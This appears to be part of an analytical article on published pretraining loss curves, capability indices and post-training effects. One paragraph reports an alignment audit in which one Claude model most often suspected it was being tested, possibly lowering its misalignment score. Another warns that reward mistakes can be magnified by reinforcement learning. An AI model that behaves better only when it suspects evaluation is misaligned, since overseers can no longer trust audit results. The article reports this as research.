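Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for limits on AI development, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports many of his figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index.

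| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so loss can be meaningfully compared only between models from the same company. Anthropic also tested Claude at its best internal settings but OpenAI's models at their public settings.

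Anthropic's curve also steepened in 2026, though less dramatically. Between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, loss fell from 0.313 to 0.279, or about 0.018 a year. Between Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the internal model in November, it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year. Comparing a released model with an internal one probably exaggerates the change, because developers have a model internally for some time before they can release it. Still, Anthropic was clearly not neglecting pretraining in the summer of 2026, when users were complaining about Claude's prose.

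The table also shows how much post-training can raise scores without improvements in pretraining. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. So if there is a single deep ability, it cannot be text prediction alone.

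METR sees no matching acceleration in two general capability indexes, its own and Epoch AI's, which is a further puzzle. Three METR researchers hypothesise that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, including for longer reasoning. They suggest that improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat, and that OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and better token use in different proportions over time. Techkoll mentions that METR reviewed their note less thoroughly than its reports.

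### Cheaper pretraining and the budget for breadth

Developers can improve pretraining without devoting a larger share of their resources to it. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, needed fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer, according to 凤凰网's account of Anthropic's disclosures. Kaplan attributes the growth in capability more to better algorithms than to additional computing power. Computing power still matters a great deal for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

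Magic, a small company, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computing power, at a cost of around $0.5 million. With savings like this, a developer can afford both a strong general base model and extensive reinforcement learning, so it gives up less by keeping its model broad. But it may still spend the savings on more coding tasks rather than fiction, since coding may bring in more revenue.

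Stronger pretrained models may also generalise more from post-training. Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time. On an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, scores fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He thinks stronger pretrained models generalise better from alignment training. The evidence is preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to suspect a test, which may partly explain its low score. If the same is true of skills, better pretraining would counteract narrowing, because models would learn more from the same post-training tasks.

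Kaplan also warns that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and intense optimisation can magnify a reward mistake in just one of them. He is concerned about safety, but such a limit would also shift training away from pretraining, its broadest stage.

### Loss on code is not a measure of breadth

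OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so its figures don't show whether pretraining improved as much on other material. A developer could lower that loss by putting more code into pretraining, and Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. Pretraining could therefore have improved rapidly while becoming more specialised. If so, comparing a finished model with its base model would miss the part of the narrowing that happened before post-training.

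OpenAI could check this by measuring the same base models' loss on held-out fiction, legal writing, history and everyday conversation. If loss has fallen at a similar pace on all of them since February 2026, the improvement is general. If it has fallen much faster on code, the training mix has probably moved towards code, although code may also be easier to improve on. The test doesn't depend on quality judgements or a particular answer format, and OpenAI could publish the results without revealing what it trained on.
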